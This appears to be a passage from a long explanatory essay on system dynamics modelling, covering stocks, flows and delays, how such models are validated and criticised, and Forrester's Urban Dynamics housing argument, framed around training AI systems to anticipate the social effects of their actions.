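# What the record of system dynamics models shows about training AI to foresee the effects of its actions on society

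## How models built from stocks, flows and feedback loops work

System dynamics is a method of simulating how firms, cities, epidemics and economies change over time. A modeller describes the system as a set of quantities that build up or run down, writes an equation for each rate of change, and uses a computer to calculate how the quantities change. The method is based on the idea that much of what happens to an organisation or a society results from how other people respond, often after a delay, to its earlier actions.

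Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised system dynamics in the 1950s. During the Second World War he had worked on servomechanisms, devices that aim a radar antenna or a gun by repeatedly measuring and correcting the error. In 1956 he moved to MIT's new management school. Forrester recalled in *The beginning of system dynamics* that managers from General Electric were puzzled because their household appliance plants sometimes worked three or four shifts and a few years later laid off half their staff. He ruled columns in a notebook for inventories, employees and orders, applied the company's hiring and inventory rules week by week, and found that employment could swing even if incoming orders never changed. Software for such simulations followed within three years, and in 1961 came the book *Industrial Dynamics*, which Lane (2022),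 in *Fons et origo*, calls the founding work of the field. The IBM computer used for much of the book's work could handle 1,500 variables, according to the MIT News Office (1961). By the early 1970s Forrester and his students had also modeled cities and the world economy.

Accounts of the General Electric episode differ on what Forrester showed. The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* credits him with showing that the firm's internal structure, not the business cycle, caused the swings. Forrester himself claimed only that the firm's rules could produce swings by themselves. A calculation on paper can establish that, but showing that the rules did produce the layoffs in Kentucky requires evidence of what happened there.

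### Stocks and flows

A stock is a quantity that accumulates over time, such as the water in a bath, the people infected with a disease or the houses standing in a city. A flow is a rate that adds to a stock or drains it, such as litres per minute, infections per day or houses built per year. *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics* (Forrester, 2009) compares them to a company's accounts, where the balance sheet lists stocks and the profit and loss statement lists flows. It also counts less tangible things as stocks, such as a person's reputation and the frustration in a group. Including them lets the method cover many more subjects, but it also brings in quantities that nobody can measure directly.

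The value of a stock at time $t$ is whatever was there at the start plus everything that has flowed in since, minus everything that has flowed out:

$$S(t) = S(0) + \int_0^t \left[\text{inflow}(u) - \text{outflow}(u)\right] du$$

A stock can therefore keep rising while its inflow falls. If 100 people a day catch an infection and 60 recover, the number infected grows by 40 a day. If new infections then drop to 80 a day and recoveries stay at 60, the number infected still grows by 20 a day. It stops growing only when new infections no longer exceed recoveries. In the textbook *Business Dynamics*, Sterman describes stocks as the source of a system's inertia and memory because a stock's current level reflects all its past inflows and outflows.

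A computer cannot add continuously, so it moves forward in small steps of length $\Delta t$:

$$S(t+\Delta t) = S(t) + \left[\text{inflow}(t) - \text{outflow}(t)\right]\Delta t$$

This is Euler's method, which assumes that flows stay constant during each step. Because they actually change, a long step gives a wrong answer. On its *Euler's method* page, the software company isee systems gives the example of a temperature that starts at 100 and falls at a rate of half its current value per unit of time. With steps of 0.5, the computer gets 75 after the first step and 56.25 after the second, when the exact answer is 60.65. Steps of 0.25 give 58.6 at the same point. Modellers shorten the step until doing so no longer changes the output in any way they care about.

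The relation between a stock and its flows can be written as a differential equation, but Forrester disliked that form. He had met MIT students who argued that water flows from the tap because the level in the glass is rising, which gets cause and effect backwards. Defining the flow as the derivative of the level had made this seem natural to them. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, so his complaint that derivatives exist only in a mathematician's imagination is best taken as a point about teaching.

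### Loops and delays

A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change. For example, more infected people cause more new infections, which add to the number of infected people. Left to itself, such a loop produces exponential growth, or exponential collapse if the initial change is downward. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Glossary* for its system dynamics course gives the doubling time as about 0.7 divided by the growth rate, so a stock growing at 10 per cent a year doubles in about seven years.

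A balancing loop counteracts a change by feeding it back with its sign reversed. Filling a glass involves one that runs from the water level to the eye, the hand, the tap and back to the water level. *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows's introduction to the subject, describes two in a heated room. The furnace moves the room's temperature towards the thermostat setting, while heat leaking through the walls moves it towards the temperature outside.

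In *A system dynamics glossary*, Ford (2019) explains how to classify a loop by marking each causal link plus if the effect moves in the same direction as the cause and minus if it moves in the opposite direction, then multiplying the signs around the loop. The loop is reinforcing if the product is positive and balancing if it is negative. A causal loop diagram shows variables joined by these signed arrows. It contains no quantities, which is a serious limit because most systems contain loops of both kinds and the outcome depends on which is stronger at the time. For example, an epidemic grows exponentially while almost everyone is still susceptible, then slows as fewer susceptible people remain, but its diagram is the same throughout. Forrester held that nobody could predict the behaviour of a model with only five stocks by studying its diagram or even its equations, which is why the method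 needs simulation.

A delay is the time between a cause and its effect on a stock or a decision. Delays involve stocks. Goods in a warehouse and pollutants in the soil, for example, leave some time after they enter. *What is System Dynamics Modeling?* (Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy, 2023) requires at least one stock in every loop. Without one, a variable would depend on its own value at the same instant and could need to have several values at once.

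### A shower that is 20 degrees too cold

A bather gets into a shower and finds the water 20 degrees colder than he wants. At each time step, he turns the tap far enough to remove half the gap he feels at that moment. The pipe is long, so each correction reaches him two steps later. The middle column below shows the gap he feels, with negative numbers for water that is too hot. The right-hand column shows the gap for a more patient bather, who corrects a quarter of it each time.

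| Step | Gap when correcting half | Gap when correcting a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | −5 | 6.25 |
| 5 | −5 | 3.75 |
| 6 | −2.5 | 2.19 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.25 |

The first bather makes his mistake at step 2. He has already ordered two corrections of 10 degrees, which together are exactly enough, but only one has arrived. He still feels a gap of 10 degrees, so he orders another 5, and the water overshoots by that amount. With no delay in the pipe, the same habit would have worked, shrinking the gap from 20 degrees to 10, 5, 2.5 and so on.

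One rule generates both columns. If $g(t)$ is the gap at step $t$ and $k$ is the fraction the bather corrects, then

$$g(t+1) = g(t) - k\,g(t-1)$$

The next gap is the current gap minus the correction the bather chose one step ago. For instance, the impatient bather's gap is 10 − ½ × 20 = 0 at step 3 and 0 − ½ × 10 = −5 at step 4. The patient bather's gap at step 3 is 15 − ¼ × 20 = 10.

To see where overshoot begins, try a solution in which the gap is multiplied by some number $r$ at every step. Substituting $r^t$ into the rule gives $r^2 - r + k = 0$, so

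$$r = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4k}}{2}$$

For $k$ up to a quarter, the square root is a real number and the gap dies away without crossing zero. Above a quarter, $1-4k$ is negative, so the roots are complex and the gap oscillates. The patient bather's $k$ is exactly a quarter, and his gap follows the formula $20(t+1)/2^t$. At $k = 1$, the bather corrects for the whole gap he feels, and the gap repeats the cycle 20, 20, 0, −20, −20, 0 without fading. When $k$ is above 1, the swings grow.

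Modellers teach this problem with a game. *World of Showers*, a textbook chapter on O'Reilly's site, puts the player at the tap and describes the usual result as repeated overshoot and undershoot. The beer game, a better-known exercise about ordering stock along a supply chain, involves the same difficulty of allowing for corrections that have not yet taken effect. The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a study of population and industry worldwide, compares a society to a blindfolded driver who steers on a passenger's instructions. The longer delay is dangerous only at speed, so the driver has to slow down, as the bather does by correcting only a quarter of the gap.

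### What belongs inside the model

The overshoot in the shower came from the bather, the tap and the pipe. Modellers call such behaviour endogenous, meaning that the model's own loops produce it. A toilet flushed elsewhere in the house would have been an exogenous influence, one that comes from outside and that the shower does not affect in return. The model boundary separates what a model computes from what it assumes or leaves out.

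George Richardson, a historian of the field, considers a model's boundary more fundamental than its feedback loops. His *Reflections on the Foundations of System Dynamics and Systems Thinking* quotes Forrester's 1968 rule, which is to look for the boundary with the fewest components inside which the behaviour under study arises. Loops then follow logically. If no cause may come from outside the boundary, each variable's causes must be among the other variables inside it. Because there are finitely many variables, any chain of causes traced backwards must eventually return to a variable already in the chain.

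His main illustration is Forrester's model of a company selling into an unlimited market. The company expands its capacity when delivery times exceed a target, which it bases on its own past performance. As orders grow, deliveries slow down and the target lengthens with them. The delays therefore never look bad enough to justify new capacity, so customers leave and the company eventually goes out of business. Its managers would probably blame weak demand, but Forrester deliberately ruled out that cause by making the market unlimited.

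The model shows convincingly that a firm can ruin itself this way, but it is not evidence that any particular firm did. Richardson himself speaks of an endogenous "bias", and a modeller who looks for causes only inside the model's boundary will find one there even if the real cause lies outside. Modellers use tests to guard against this, though some critics have found them too weak.

### Three things to ask of a model

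People use the same model for three purposes, and it can be good for one and useless for another. The first is to predict a value at a particular time, for example that the water will be 5 degrees too hot at step 4. The second is to predict a pattern, for example that a bather who corrects half the gap will overshoot. The third is to compare policies, for example correcting half the gap with correcting a quarter of it.

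Suppose the modeller has misjudged the pipe and corrections really take three steps to arrive. The impatient bather's gap now runs 20, 20, 20, 10, 0, −10, −15. The dated forecast has failed, since at step 4 the water is exactly right, and the overshoot is three times as deep as the model indicated. The prediction that he would overshoot survives. The prediction that the patient bather would not overshoot fails, though narrowly: his water gets almost 3 degrees too hot, because the safe fraction has dropped from a quarter to 4/27, or about 15 per cent. Yet the ranking holds. Anyone anxious to avoid a scald should still prefer the quarter to the half. (Someone who mainly hates cold water might not, and the model cannot settle that for him.)

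Modellers have usually claimed that their models can show patterns of behaviour and how different runs compare, but not the value a variable will have on a given date. Meadows wrote that studies of this kind usually explore what would happen if various driving factors unfolded in different ways, rather than predict what will happen. *Varieties of System Dynamics Practice* (Graham, 2011) quotes Forrester's 1961 view that the numerical constants are the "least important aspect of a model", since behaviour is insensitive to many of them. But some constants do matter, and in the shower example, whether anyone gets scalded depends on whether one constant is a quarter or a half.

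*The Limits to Growth* makes a prediction despite its disclaimer. Its charts omit the vertical scales to emphasize general shapes, and the text says that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". But a few pages earlier it states that, without major change in the present system, growth in population and industry "will certainly stop within the next century". This predicts a pattern under a stated condition and by a deadline, so it is fair to judge the model by it.

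### The question for AI

Forrester thought that people are often right about the pieces of a system, such as who knows what and who wants what, but entirely unreliable at working out how the pieces will behave together. A computer can work that out without error, provided that someone has got the pieces right. He also believed that the skill carries over from one field to another. The core of his inventory and employment model has the same structure as a clock pendulum. He said that he once heard some doctors describe an experimental treatment, recalled how his model of a city behaved, and correctly guessed that the patient's pancreas would atrophy. The story is limited evidence, because it is a single success that Forrester reported himself.

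An AI system that advises millions of people, or trades, hires and orders goods on their behalf, faces a problem like the bather's. Its actions change what people do, and the results come back late and mixed with the effects of everything it has done since. Developers could use post-training, the training a language model gets after its initial training on text, to teach such a system to look for stocks, feedback loops and corrections that have not yet taken effect. Would that help it foresee the effects of its actions on society?

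## How modellers test a feedback model, and why critics were not satisfied

An explanation that a modeller finds inside the model's boundary is worth little until someone has tried hard to disprove it. Behaviour validity is how well a model's output matches observed history. Structural validity is how well its causal links match those in the world, so that it gives the right output for the right reasons. Since the 1960s, modellers and their critics have argued over how to establish each kind of validity and who decides when a model has passed.

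### Validity for a purpose

Forrester argued in *Industrial Dynamics* that a model is sound if it does what its user needs. "Validity, as an abstract concept divorced from purpose, has no useful meaning," he wrote. Sterman (1983) quotes this passage with approval in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*. A growth model that omits the business cycle, for example, may suit someone studying the next fifty years but not a firm planning next year's production.

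Forrester also denied that any test could be fully objective, since people must first judge that the procedure and its goals are acceptable. Sterman's example is the t-test, which economists use to decide whether an estimated effect differs from zero. The test assumes that the equation has the right form and that the variables contain no measurement error. If either assumption is false, a poor score may reflect bad data rather than the absence of an effect. Mass and Senge, in *Alternative Tests for the Selection of Model Variables*, went further, arguing that such statistics test the usefulness of the data, not the specification of the model.

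For Forrester, the ultimate test of a model was whether the people who used it ended up with better-run organisations. This evidence arrives only after someone has acted on the model's advice. Arthur and Winch point out in *Extending model validity concepts and measurements in system dynamics* that even then nobody can be sure what caused the improvement, because other things have changed in the meantime. Modellers therefore need tests they can run before anyone acts on the advice.

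### Seventeen tests in three groups

In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge, a colleague at MIT, published a list of 17 tests. Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, count five tests of a model's structure, eight of its behaviour and four of its implications for policy.

For the structure tests, the modeller mostly inspects the equations. The modeller checks whether the decision rules match how people really decide, whether each constant corresponds to something in the world, whether the important part of the problem is inside the model's boundary, and whether each equation still makes sense when its inputs are extreme. The modeller also checks that the units on both sides of each equation agree, which is called dimensional consistency.

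Suppose a town has 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 are susceptible to an infection and 100 are infectious, and each person has 10 contacts a month. A careless modeller calculates the monthly contacts between the two groups as 10 × 9,000 × 100, or 9 million. Checking the units reveals the mistake without any data on the disease, because the product is in contacts times people per month instead of contacts per month. Dividing by the population of 10,000 corrects the units and gives 900. That figure makes sense, because the susceptible people have 90,000 contacts a month in total and one person in a hundred is infectious.

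Professional modellers also make mistakes with units. In *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, Wakeland and Hoarfrost (2005) ran a full set of tests, based on the 1980 list, on a published model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury. In an hour of checking units, they found that several conversion factors were missing and that several equations contained scaling factors with no real-world meaning. Wakeland had helped build the model, and its builders had chosen not to use the software's unit-checking feature.

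In the behaviour tests, the modeller runs the model and checks whether it reproduces and predicts the patterns of the real system, whether it also works for other systems of the same kind, and whether small changes in its assumptions alter its behaviour. Another test subjects the model to extreme conditions. Wakeland and Hoarfrost raised and lowered 14 inputs one at a time until the output stopped being believable. Resistance in the veins could range only from 0.8 to 1.75 times its normal value, and arterial pressure could not fall below 85 per cent of normal. A doctor should therefore not use the model for a patient whose arterial pressure has dropped by a fifth, even if it fits other patients well.

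Modellers use policy tests to find out whether a model's recommendations hold when the constants or the boundary change, whether the model correctly predicts how a system responds to a new policy, and whether following its advice improves matters. Wakeland and Hoarfrost compared the model's pressures with those recorded when researchers raised and lowered the heads of patients' beds and changed the patients' breathing rates. The model could reproduce the response to the bed but not the response to breathing, so it gives no basis for advice on ventilation. The failure is stronger evidence than the success, because the researchers had used data from the same patients to set the model's constants and the model still could not match their response.

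Hospitals can repeat that experiment with the next patient, but a government that changes its housing or energy policy usually gets one attempt, with nothing to compare it against. Modellers of societies therefore depend much more on the structure and behaviour tests.

### Two structures that fit the same past

The most popular behaviour test is comparison with history, and a small example shows why modellers distrust it. Take a stock that starts at 1. In one model it grows at 3 per cent a year without limit. In the other, growth starts at almost the same rate but slows as the stock nears a ceiling of 100:

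$$\frac{dS}{dt} = 0.03\,S \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = 0.03\,S\left(1-\frac{S}{100}\right)$$

The solutions are

$$S(t) = e^{0.03t} \qquad\qquad S(t) = \frac{100}{1+99\,e^{-0.03t}}$$

| Years | Growth without limit | Growth towards a ceiling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 6.05 | 5.76 | 4.8% |
| 90 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 12% |
| 120 | 36.6 | 27.0 | 26% |
| 150 | 90.0 | 47.6 | 47% |

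After 30 years, the difference between the two is too small for most economic statistics to measure. After 150 years, one is nearly twice the other, and after 300 years they are about 8,100 and 99.

Calibration, the adjustment of a model's numbers to match past data, makes them even harder to tell apart. Suppose the ceiling is real and a modeller who does not know about it fits unlimited growth to the first 30 years. A growth rate of 2.95 per cent gives a curve that stays within 0.2 per cent of the data. Its forecast for year 150 is 84, but the true figure is 48. Sterman quotes the economist Phelps Brown, who found it "fatally easy to get a good fit" when many economic series rise and fall together.

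The two structures differ in their predictions for conditions that have not occurred. If the stock stood at 200, it would grow by 6 a year in the first model and shrink by 6 a year in the second. The 30-year record cannot show which is right. To choose between them, a modeller has to know what the stock consists of and whether it needs land, food or customers that could run out.

### An invented epidemic and three faulty models of it

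It is hard to find out how well such tests work, because nobody knows the true structure of a real economy or epidemic. In *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* (1989), Yaman Barlas got round this by using a simulated disease as "reality". People went from susceptible to infected, then contagious, recognisably ill, immune and susceptible again. Everyone except the recognisably ill contributed to the birth rate. An imaginary analyst could see only the number of recognisably ill people, which rose and fell about every 32 months around a growing trend.

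Barlas then built three models with deliberate faults. All matched the series well enough to pass the usual comparisons of period, amplitude and trend. The first matched it about as well as a second run of the invented epidemic with different random noise did. He then gave each model three more tests, in which he made recovery impossible, changed some constants to see whether the model was sensitive where "reality" was not, and altered the system in a way whose true result he knew.

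| Fault in the model | Recovery made impossible | Constants changed | System altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed inflow of 23 people a month replaces births | Illness keeps rising in mild cycles; in "reality" it rises and then declines | Passes | With permanent immunity, the gaps between outbreaks stay constant; in "reality" they shorten |
| Immunity lasts for ever | The usual cycles continue | With fertility halved, the period goes from 35 to 60; in "reality" only the trend becomes flatter | With no population growth, illness rises and falls once; in "reality" it keeps cycling |
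| Many small simplifications | Illness grows persistently | With recovery time doubled, the cycles almost vanish; in "reality" they get stronger | Passes, with minor problems |

The most instructive model assumed that immunity was permanent. In the invented epidemic, the cycles came from people losing their immunity and catching the disease again. Barlas's imaginary analyst had ruled that out, then saw cycles in the data and raised the model's birth rate until new susceptible people arrived fast enough to produce them. The model gave the right output for the wrong reason, so anyone using it to control the cycles would have concluded that family planning was the answer.

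Making recovery impossible revealed flaws in all three models. Changing the constants did not reveal the flaw in the model with the fixed inflow, and altering the system produced hardly any evidence against the one with many small simplifications. But Barlas could run his "reality" without recovery and see what happened. An analyst of a real disease must work out the result from theory or experts' knowledge, and could be wrong. And because Barlas's "reality" was itself a feedback model, we can learn little from the experiment about systems that fluctuate mainly because of outside causes.

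Even so, it supports the order of work that Barlas recommends in *Model Validation in System Dynamics* (1994). Modellers should first check the equations directly, then run tests like these three, and compare the output with historical patterns only once they have confidence in the structure. If a model fails one of the earlier tests, they should revise its structure and not just adjust its constants. He presented the same three stages in *Formal aspects of model validity and validation in system dynamics* (1996).

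### What the error can still reveal

Sterman agreed that historical fit is a weak test but thought modellers were wrong to neglect it. They typically printed a graph of the model's output beside the data and let readers judge whether the two were close enough, which economists found sloppy. Sterman recommended measuring the error and then working out what kind of error it was.

He started from the mean squared error. If $S_t$ is the simulated value at time $t$ and $A_t$ the actual one, it is the average of $(S_t - A_t)^2$. The econometrician Henri Theil had split it into three parts:

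$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(S_t-A_t)^2 = (\bar S-\bar A)^2 + (s_S-s_A)^2 + 2(1-r)\,s_S\,s_A$$

Here $\bar S$ and $\bar A$ are the means of the two series, $s_S$ and $s_A$ their standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between them. Dividing each part by the total gives three fractions that add up to one:

$$U^M=\frac{(\bar S-\bar A)^2}{\text{MSE}},\qquad U^S=\frac{(s_S-s_A)^2}{\text{MSE}},\qquad U^C=\frac{2(1-r)\,s_S\,s_A}{\text{MSE}}$$

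$U^M$ is the share of the error due to bias, where the model is too high or too low on average. $U^S$ is the share due to unequal variation, where the model's swings or trend are too large or too small. $U^C$ is the share due to unequal covariation, where the model has about the right average and spread but moves at the wrong times. A made-up series with a single cycle shows each kind of error separately.

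| Series | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Mean squared error | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | | |
| Model A | 15 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 25 | All bias |
| Model B | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 50 | All unequal variation |
| Model C | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 100 | All unequal covariation |

Model C has the largest total error, although its cycle is exactly right except that it runs a year late. It is the worst of the three at predicting the figure for year 4, but it is better than Model B at predicting how large the swings will be. The total error alone does not show this. Forrester had argued that random disturbances make exact prediction of a social system impossible beyond a quarter of its natural cycle, even with a perfect model. If he was right, a good model will often have errors like Model C's.

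Sterman applied the method to a model of energy and the American economy, comparing its output with about 30 years of data. The model's figures for investment were off by 11.7 per cent (the root mean square of the percentage errors), but nearly 90 per cent of the squared error was unequal covariation. Actual investment had fluctuated around the model's smooth path with the business cycle, which the model left out on purpose. Its figures for energy consumption after losses were off by 9.7 per cent, and nearly two-thirds of the squared error was unequal variation. This was because the model, as a simplification, held the efficiency of energy conversion and distribution at 80 per cent, while in the United States it fell from 88 to 70 per cent.

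Sterman's explanation for investment is convincing, but the error in the energy price is harder to excuse. It was the largest, at 14 per cent, and 58 per cent of the squared error was bias, which by his own account should raise questions about a model's assumptions. The real price fell by over 30 per cent between 1950 and 1970, and the model missed part of the fall. Sterman replied that he could easily have tuned the model to match, but only with ad hoc adjustments that would add nothing to its value for studying long-term trends. He was right not to tune it, as Barlas's permanent-immunity model shows. But the energy price was central to this model, which was built to study how depletion and rising energy prices affect growth. A modeller who doesn't say beforehand which errors would matter can excuse any error by saying the model is suitable for its purpose.

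Modellers still disagree about how closely a model should match historical data. Featherston and Doolan, in *A Critical Review of the Criticisms of System Dynamics*, contrast Forrester's view that only the general character of past behaviour matters with Sterman's textbook, which places more emphasis on numerical fit. They also report that some modellers, especially consultants, consider historical fit the most important test.

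### The critics' case and the reply

The first objection was that the method had no objective tests. In 1968 the management scholars Ansoff and Slevin complained that Forrester had not stated a clear criterion of validity or how closely a model should match the facts. They quoted another critic, Harvey Wagner, who wondered whether industrial dynamics was science or one scientist's judgement. Others, including the economist William Nordhaus in his 1973 attack on Forrester's world model, objected that the models contained relationships nobody had measured. In *Some Controversies on Predictive and Non-Predictive Validation Strategies for Dynamic, Socio-Economic Models*, Sommer (1981) was milder and asked only that modellers accept statistical tests as one stage among several.

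Barlas and Carpenter answered the critics in *A Fundamental Philosophy of Science Question and Validation of System Dynamics Models* (1987) with an argument from the history of philosophy, which they published again in the field's journal in 1990. They said the critics relied on logical empiricism, an early twentieth-century school whose followers thought scientists could tell whether a theory was true by comparing it with neutral facts. Thomas Kuhn and others had since argued that what scientists observe depends on the theories they already hold, and that a scientific community accepts a theory through argument. On this view, no model is simply true or false, and validating one is a gradual "conversation" that builds confidence in its usefulness. Barlas and Carpenter still considered formal tests valuable evidence within that conversation.

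They also set a demanding standard. A model that records correlations needs only to predict well, but in a system dynamics model each equation is a causal claim. A critic can therefore refute the model by showing that one equation contradicts known causes, even if the model's output agrees with the data.

The reply rebuts the demand for a test free of all judgement, since economists' own methods would fail it too. It does less to show that any particular model is good. People can agree on a model because it is good, because they paid for it, or because it supports what they already thought. Forrester remarked in 1968 that he had never met a lasting disagreement about validity where the system, the model and the purpose were all clear. That is weak evidence, since modellers and clients who shared the same blind spots would also agree. Part of Ansoff and Slevin's complaint is therefore still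 valid, because a modeller who chooses a standard by judgement can still announce it before running the model.

Forrester defended including unmeasured relationships by arguing that leaving a variable out amounts to assuming that it has no effect, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". This is a good reason to include a rough estimate, but the estimate may still be inaccurate, so the modeller should test and report whether changing it would change the advice.

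Measurement does not guarantee a sound structure either. Nordhaus later built a model called DICE to link the economy with the climate, and estimated from data that 64 per cent of emitted carbon dioxide is added to the stock in the atmosphere. *All Models Are Wrong* (Sterman, 2002) points out that the model had no stock to hold the remaining 36 per cent, or the carbon that later left the atmosphere, so both disappeared from the model. This breaks the conservation of matter. Correcting the error increases the warming from a given amount of emissions, which undermines the model's conclusion that the best carbon taxes are low. A successor model does conserve carbon. Checking where each flow goes would have exposed the error, which a close fit to past data did not reveal.

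The most damaging criticism comes from modellers themselves, who say the field recommends these tests but seldom runs them. Arthur and Winch cite a 1992 survey by Scholl, which found that the field made little use of the Forrester and Senge tests. Richardson told Zagonel and Corbet he feared the list was "so daunting that maybe lots of folks never use any of it". Sterman wrote in *All Models Are Wrong*, "Many important tests are simply never done." He added that modellers rarely test a model's boundary or how it represents decisions, although these usually affect the results far more than its constants do.

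One old survey and the impressions of two leading practitioners cannot show how often modellers skip the tests today. Nobody in this exchange claimed that thorough testing was normal, though, and the time the tests take is a poor excuse for skipping them. Wakeland and Hoarfrost needed about 96 hours for the full set. They spent 37 of those hours varying the constants, which led to few insights and no changes in the model. They learned much more from nine hours testing extreme conditions and two testing patients of different sizes. They scored the benefits by their own judgement and on a single model, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

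### What the tests would require of an AI's reasoning

An AI that predicts the effects of its advice is also using a model, even if it writes no equations. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients on a waiting list, receives 100 new referrals a week and treats 100 patients a week. An AI advises it to offer 20 more appointments a week and predicts that the list will be cleared in 50 weeks. The units are right, since 1,000 patients divided by 20 patients a week is 50 weeks. The prediction also fits the hospital's records, which show a steady 100 referrals a week.

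Because the length of the list has never changed, those records would look the same if referrals depended on it. Local doctors may, for example, send fewer patients when the wait is long. If one extra referral a week arrives for every 25 patients the list shrinks by, the list will stop shrinking at 500. To pass a test like Barlas's, the AI would have to notice that the records fit both structures, say what each predicts once the new appointments begin, and look for a hospital where waiting times did change. To meet the surviving part of the critics' first complaint, it would also have to say in advance what result would prove it wrong.

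The economist Milton Friedman held that a hypothesis needs only to predict well, however unrealistic its assumptions. A developer who rewards a language model only when its forecasts come true is applying Friedman's standard, and an AI could meet it just as the permanent-immunity model matched the epidemic. Its forecasts would then fail when somebody changed the system, and the purpose of advice is to change the system. Forecasts of what happens after a change are therefore much better training material than forecasts of trends that continue.

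A simulation's equations produce its output, but a language model's answer may not depend on the reasoning it has written down. Developers can check this with a version of the sensitivity test, in which they tell the AI that referrals do rise as the list shrinks and see whether its forecast of 50 weeks changes. Software can run thousands of such checks in the time that Wakeland and Hoarfrost spent on one model. But Barlas knew how his system would behave under conditions that nobody had yet seen, whereas analysts of real systems do not, and software cannot give them that knowledge.

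## Urban Dynamics: a city model that advised against low-cost housing

Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* (1969) describes a computer model of a city. He concluded from the model that building low-cost housing makes a struggling city worse and that demolishing slum housing helps it recover. American cities were then in turmoil, and riots had broken out in 164 of them by the end of 1967, according to Wood (2012) in *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*. The federal government had created the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in 1965 to look for remedies, and low-cost housing was one of the main ones.

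### Where the model came from

John Collins, who had been mayor of Boston for eight years, became a visiting professor at MIT in 1968 and took the office next to Forrester's. Forrester had never worked on cities. He proposed that they build a model together and asked for advisers who knew urban problems firsthand and could spare half a day a week, probably for months. Forrester recalled that Collins answered, "They'll be here on Wednesday afternoon," and called in people from politics and business.

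The model came more from these conversations than from statistics. Forrester defended this way of working in a late interview, InfiniteMIT's *Jay Forrester SM ’45 (Part 2)*. He suggested, for the sake of argument, that people's heads hold a million times as much information as books and newspapers, which hold a million times as much as anyone has measured. But what a modeller learns from conversations depends on whom he asks, and Forrester's account of the Wednesday meetings mentions no tenants.

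The simulated city occupies a fixed area of land and has nine main stocks.

| | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business structures | New enterprise | Mature business | Declining industry |
| Housing | Premium | Worker | Underemployed |
| People | Managers and professionals | Labour | Underemployed |

The underemployed include people without jobs and people in unskilled or marginal work. Buildings move to the right in the table as they age. Older factories employ fewer workers, while older houses hold more residents. Jarzynka (2006), in *Low Income Housing in the Context of Jay Forrester’s Urban Dynamics*, notes that the model gives low-income housing twice the density of middle-income housing and four times that of premium housing. Over 250 simulated years, the city grows, fills its land and then stagnates, with too few jobs for its underemployed residents.

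*How Small System Dynamics Models Can Help the Public Policy Process*, by Ghaffarzadegan, Lyneis and Richardson, traces the decline in a version of the model with only three stocks: housing, business structures and people. At first, reinforcing loops dominate because each new building makes the city more attractive to other builders. As land runs out, construction slows, but less for housing than for businesses, so homes go on attracting people after jobs have become scarce. The decline depends on two assumptions, that housing lasts longer than business premises and that housing is easier to build in a crowded city. Without these assumptions, the simulated city does not decay, although unemployment still rises.

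They add that modellers could easily calibrate this version to the populations of New York, Chicago and Philadelphia. New York is an awkward example, since by 2000 it had more residents than ever. Even a good match would be weak evidence that the model's structure is right.

### Why more housing leaves fewer jobs per household

Forrester's argument depends on migration. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971), he defines an area's attractiveness as the combined effect of everything that makes people move there or leave. People move to the more attractive areas until crowding, unemployment and other drawbacks have made all areas about equally attractive. So if a city improves one thing, its population grows until something else gets worse.

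A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works for one class of household. Suppose a city has $H$ homes, $J$ jobs and $P$ households, and that households move in or out until

$$\frac{H}{P}\times\frac{J}{P}=0.8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P=\sqrt{\frac{HJ}{0.8}}$$

The left side is the city's attractiveness, and 0.8 is the attractiveness of everywhere else. The city starts with 100,000 homes, 80,000 jobs and 100,000 households.

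| Policy | Households | Homes per 100 households | Jobs per 100 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Build 10,000 homes, and nobody moves | 100,000 | 110 | 80 |
| Build 10,000 homes, and people move in | 104,881 | 105 | 76 |
| Build them on land that held 8,000 jobs | 99,499 | 111 | 72 |
| Demolish 10,000 homes, and 8,000 jobs replace them | 99,499 | 90 | 88 |
| Demolish 10,000 homes, and no jobs replace them | 94,868 | 95 | 84 |

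If nobody moves, the new homes bring only benefits. Once people can move, about 4,900 households come for the homes, but the number of jobs stays the same. If the homes also take land from businesses, there are only 72 jobs for every 100 households. Forrester called low-cost housing a "double-edged sword" because it attracts people who need jobs and uses land where businesses could have employed them.

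In his full model, the city also attracts fewer skilled workers and loses more of them as the ratio of underemployed people to skilled workers rises. Having a housing programme in itself makes the city more attractive to the underemployed, by a factor of up to three. When Jarzynka ran Forrester's model with 5 per cent of underemployed housing demolished each year, the number of underemployed people fell, the number of skilled workers rose, and more underemployed people became skilled workers. However, crowding increased among those who stayed.

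Forrester tested three other programmes: creating jobs for the unemployed, training them, and giving the city federal money. He reported that all four ranged from neutral to highly detrimental, whether judged by the city's economic health or by their long-run effect on the poor. Ghaffarzadegan and his co-authors repeated the jobs test in their small version of the model. When they switched off the loops linking employment to migration and business construction, the extra jobs reduced unemployment. With the loops on, migration to the city offset that gain and businesses built slightly less. An official who ignores migration is therefore reasoning sensibly when he favours the programme, but from an incomplete picture of the city.

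### Whether businesses take the cleared land

The last two rows of the table differ only in whether employers move onto the cleared land. Kenneth Rider examined this issue for New York in *An Examination of Four Housing Policies for New York City* (1972), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He started from Forrester's model and built an economic model of the city's housing market, using New York's figures for housing stock, rents, operating expenses and returns on capital. He tested several policies under a range of assumptions.

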